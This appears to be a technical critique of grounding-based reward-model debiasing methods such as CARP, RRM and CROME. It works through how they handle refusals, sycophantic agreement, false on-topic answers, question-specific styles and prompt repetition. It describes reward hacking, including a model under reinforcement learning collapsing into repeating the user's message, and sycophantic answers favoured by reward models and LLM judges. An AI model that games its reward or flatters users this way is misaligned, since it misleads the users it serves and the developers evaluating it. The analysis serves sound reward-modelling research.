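Lu and colleagues try to protect refusals with a threshold $\tau$. Let $\delta$ be the chosen response's SAS minus the rejected one's, so a positive $\delta$ means the chosen response fits the prompt worse. The loss includes the term $k\delta$ only when $\delta \le \tau$, and pairs above the threshold get an ordinary Bradley–Terry update. Without this rule, a chosen refusal with a large positive $\delta$ would push the sigmoid close to 1, and the reward model would learn almost nothing from the pair.

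They tested four thresholds on the 2B model:

| Threshold | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.97% | 70.09% | 73.94% |
| 0.005 | 79.05% | 71.56% | 74.54% |
| 0.01 | 77.57% | 69.46% | 73.13% |
| 1.0 | 65.68% | 64.43% | 66.83% |
| Ordinary training, no SAS term | 83.24% | 66.18% | 72.46% |

Lu and colleagues call the run at 0 the baseline without a threshold, which contradicts their own definition. By that definition, 0 is the strictest setting in the table, since it drops the SAS term whenever the chosen response fits even slightly worse. The run at 1.0 has practically no threshold. In the example they print, the SAS values are about 0.77 and differ by 0.005, so a difference above 1 should almost never occur. If 0 turned the threshold off, the runs at 0 and 1.0 would be nearly identical, but their safety scores are 12 points apart.

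On this reading, the threshold matters much more than the paper claims. It raises safety accuracy by about 13 points rather than one. Without it, CARP at 2B does worse than ordinary training, both overall and on reasoning. The threshold of 0.005 affects only about 7% of the training pairs, so the reward model seems to learn a great deal from the pairs in which people chose a clearly worse-fitting response. The differences among the three lowest thresholds are small enough to be noise.

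The threshold also changes what the loss rewards. The earlier result, that CARP's best score is the ordinary score minus $k\,\mathrm{SAS}$, no longer holds, because whether the term applies now depends on which response the labeller chose. Take a refusal that fits worse than a harmful answer by more than $\tau$, and suppose that a share $p$ of labellers choose the refusal. If $k\delta$ is in the hundreds, as the printed SAS values imply, minimising the average loss gives

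$$r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{harmful}} = \log\frac{2p-1}{1-p} \qquad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where ordinary training would give $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. When 90% of labellers choose the refusal, its lead is 2.08 points instead of 2.20, which is hardly a change. When 60% do, the refusal ends up 0.69 points behind instead of 0.41 ahead. It needs two-thirds of the labellers to break even.

A refusal that fits the prompt only slightly worse gets no protection. With $k$ = 32,000 and a difference of 0.003, the term stays in the loss and the formula subtracts 96 points from the refusal's lead. This may create an odd incentive to refuse vaguely rather than name what is being refused.

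### A user's mistaken claim

Sycophancy covers both flattery and agreement, but only flattery fits the premise that spurious features don't depend on the prompt. "What a brilliant question!" is flattery under any prompt, whereas "The answer is B" agrees with the user only if the user proposed B. The agreement probe in *One Bias After Another* therefore uses responses that give the user's suggested answer as its positive examples, so the same sentence can be positive under one prompt and negative under another.

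Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why its builders made it so wide. An answer that accepts the claim and explains the width follows the question closely. A correction has to discuss distance and eyesight, which fit a slightly different question better. A measure of fit may therefore give a higher score to the answer that accepts the mistake. The effect could be small, since a correction often repeats the claim to deny it and so uses most of the same words.

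The 87.7% success rate in Lu and colleagues' decoder tests is evidence about padding and flattery, not about agreement with the user. Half of the rewrites were meant to be more sycophantic, but the instructions required all facts, conclusions and stance to stay the same and allowed only additions such as compliments and polite preambles.

RRM's extra pairs don't help either. The answer that accepts the user's mistake and the one that corrects it are both on topic, so both rank above any answer taken from another prompt, and only the original human label separates them. A length penalty can make the problem worse, because "Yes, exactly" is shorter than an explanation of why the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues found that projecting out agreement reduces some harmful agreement but also removes much of the helpful kind.

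The safeguard in such cases therefore depends on the labels, so it matters who provides them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language model judges favoured sycophantic responses about 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. A sycophantic response need not endorse a factual error, so these figures don't directly measure the Great Wall case, but they suggest that a grounded reward model trained on labels from language models would have a weaker safeguard than one trained on human labels.

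### A false answer on the right topic

The SAS formula does not depend on whether a response is true. In their printed example, Lu and colleagues compare a plain answer about tacos with a gushing rewrite, and both claim that some places call tacos burritos. Burritos are a different dish, but the word is as good a clue to a question about Mexican food as any true detail would be.

Wrong solutions to mathematics problems are even harder to detect. CARP's decoder rated the chosen response as the better fit to the prompt in 47 of 100 pairs of mathematics responses, about what chance would produce.

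CARP relies on the preference labels for factuality, but it learns less from a label when the false answer fits the prompt better than the true one. With $k$ as large as 64,000, small incidental differences in wording could determine which labels affect training.

CARP's gains on RewardBench's reasoning prompts suggest that the model still learned something about correctness from the labels. But when both answers in a pair are on topic and one is wrong, telling them apart requires a signal other than fit to the prompt. In mathematics, an automatic verifier can provide that signal. For factual questions, Lu and colleagues suggest adding retrieved documents.

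CROME deals with this case most directly, because its edited pairs can include two nearly identical responses where the one with a factual error is marked as worse. Correcting for length or projecting it out does not help the reward model choose between two answers of the same length. At most, these methods keep a padded wrong answer from scoring higher than a short right one.

### Styles that belong to one kind of question

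CARP's decoder can absorb a habit that all responses share, but not one tied to a kind of question. The proof rules such habits out by assuming that the artifacts' contribution to a response's embedding averages zero for every intent:

$$\mathbb{E}[g(z) \mid w] = 0$$

Here $w$ is the prompt's intent, $z$ is the artifacts, and $g(z)$ is what the artifacts add to the embedding. Any other constant would work just as well as zero.

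If answers to requests for advice usually have bullet points and factual answers don't, the average artifact is instead some function of the intent, $\mu(w)$, and the embedding of a response becomes

$$e_y = \big[f(w) + \mu(w)\big] + \big[g(z) - \mu(w)\big]$$

The second bracket averages zero for every intent, so if the proof's other assumptions still hold, the whole argument goes through with $f + \mu$ in place of $f$. But the assumption that artifacts are independent of intent fails, and the term for the prompt's intent now includes the usual style of answers to such prompts.

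Suppose one number in the prompt's embedding is 1 for requests for advice and 0 for factual questions. In the training data, features for advisory vocabulary and bullet points are both 1 in answers to requests for advice and both 0 in factual answers. A decoder trained by gradient descent from zero weights will give each feature a weight of 0.5. It then reconstructs the number perfectly from good advice in bullet points, but with a squared error of 0.25 from equally good advice in plain paragraphs. Sampling four responses per prompt doesn't help, because all four have bullet points. Real features are less perfectly correlated, but bullet points will get some weight whenever vocabulary alone is an imperfect sign of advice.

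Some evidence suggests that surface features vary in this way. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a tool that searches a labelled dataset for features that predict the labels, and applies it to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the part that tests staying on topic, length and formatting were the main signs of a rejected response, and nine of the ten strongest features did not involve particular words. In the part on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Some of this variation may reflect how the benchmark's developers built each part rather than how people write, and the tool can miss features it cannot express.

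CROME starts from a more suitable definition. Srivastava and colleagues allow spurious attributes to correlate with the prompt, and call an attribute spurious if its relation to the reward could change when other people or models write and label the answers. Bullet points in advice would be spurious if one group of labellers preferred them and another didn't. But a reward model that favours bullet points only in advice would still fit CROME's ties under unrelated prompts, as would one that rewards length only in on-topic answers.

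Post-hoc corrections also have trouble with these cases. A single markdown penalty lowers the scores of advice and factual answers by the same amount, even though the reward model overrates bullet points in advice and may not in factual answers. A developer could fit a separate correction for each kind of question, but would then have to name the kind as well as the feature. *One Bias After Another* similarly concludes that a simple global correction, such as a linear probe, can't remove reward models' preferences for the style of particular language models, because these preferences can come from several sources that depend on the prompt.

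### Repeating the question

If the score measures how well someone could recover the prompt from the response, the easiest way to raise it is to repeat the prompt in the response. CARP models a response's embedding as $f(w)$, which comes from the intent, plus $g(z)$, which comes from artifacts, and the ideal decoder needs only $f(w)$. Nothing in this model requires the response to contain an answer. A neat restatement of the question with no padding is close to pure $f(w)$, so it should have a low SAS.

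This is an inference, since Lu and colleagues' tests cover padding, flattery and drift but not repetition. The decoder was trained on real answers, so it might perform poorly on a bare repetition. The effect would also depend on which tokens' activations represent the response.

The closest experiment is in *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which trained a conversational model on Reddit threads and used a second model to score each reply by how well it predicted the user's message. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 replies worked well and gave more varied replies than ordinary generation. But when the same score was the reward for reinforcement learning, the reward kept improving while the model easily collapsed into repeating the user's message. Reinforcement learning can move the model to new replies, while selection can only pick from those it already writes, few of which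 are plain repetitions.

With CARP, answers that open by paraphrasing the question are a more plausible problem than the collapse Zhang and colleagues saw, because CARP also uses human labels and their experiment had none. In Wang and colleagues' attack on FLIP, a paraphrased instruction made a rejected response look better, which shows that such text can fool a method of this kind. Lu and colleagues tested CARP only with best-of-8, where the problem is least likely to appear. Zhang and colleagues' selected replies were also about 40% longer than those from ordinary generation. Their sampling method may explain part of the difference, but each extra sentence also provides another clue to the prompt.

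*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) addresses a related problem in reasoning over long documents. It rewards a model for using phrases from the relevant passages. A model that copied everything would also earn a high reward, so the method subtracts a penalty for phrases from irrelevant passages. This works when someone has marked which passages matter. In a short question, every word is relevant, so the penalty would be zero.

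Methods that correct named biases do better in this case. A length penalty lowers the score for the repeated text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists words shared with the prompt among its five biases, so it treats as a flaw something that scoring by fit to the prompt may reward.

Longer conversations could make both repetition and agreement harder to handle. Lu and colleagues trained and tested CARP mainly on single prompts and responses, and note that a user's intention can change from one turn to the next. If a user asks for a history of the Roman army and then writes "only the navy, please", another page about legions still fits most of the conversation but ignores the latest request.

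### Repairs and what they require

Thresholds are the easiest fix, but they work only during training, because you have to know which response the labeller chose to apply one. A developer who subtracts SAS from a finished reward model's scores doesn't have that information and can only reduce $k$, which weakens the correction in every case.

Scoring responses by what a good response to the prompt should achieve, instead of by their fit to its literal content, would help with more of the cases. For the email question, that would include not helping with a break-in. CROME's list of wanted qualities comes close to this. Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 13.18 points on RewardBench's safety prompts, though the method depends on the language model that writes the list.

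Preference labels can catch bad refusals, endorsed mistakes and false answers if the labellers noticed them. They are less useful against a style that the labellers like. A developer can also add a correction for a named bias, which may be the simplest solution for repeated questions.

| Case | Length penalty | Activation projection | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | Favours the refusal, but also favours needless refusals | A refusal direction would treat good and needless refusals alike | CARP can penalise the refusal; RRM can label a borrowed one the loser |
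| Agreeing with a user's mistake | Can favour a short "yes" over a correction | Removes helpful agreement too | May reward the agreement |
| False answer on the right topic | No effect at equal length | No effect unless a named bias favoured the false answer | Fit can't detect it; CROME's edited pairs can |
| Style tied to one kind of question | Same penalty for every kind | Same direction for every kind | CARP can learn the style as part of the intent |
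| Repeating the question | Deducts points for the extra text | Could remove overlap with the prompt, if someone names it | Probably rewards it (untested for CARP) |
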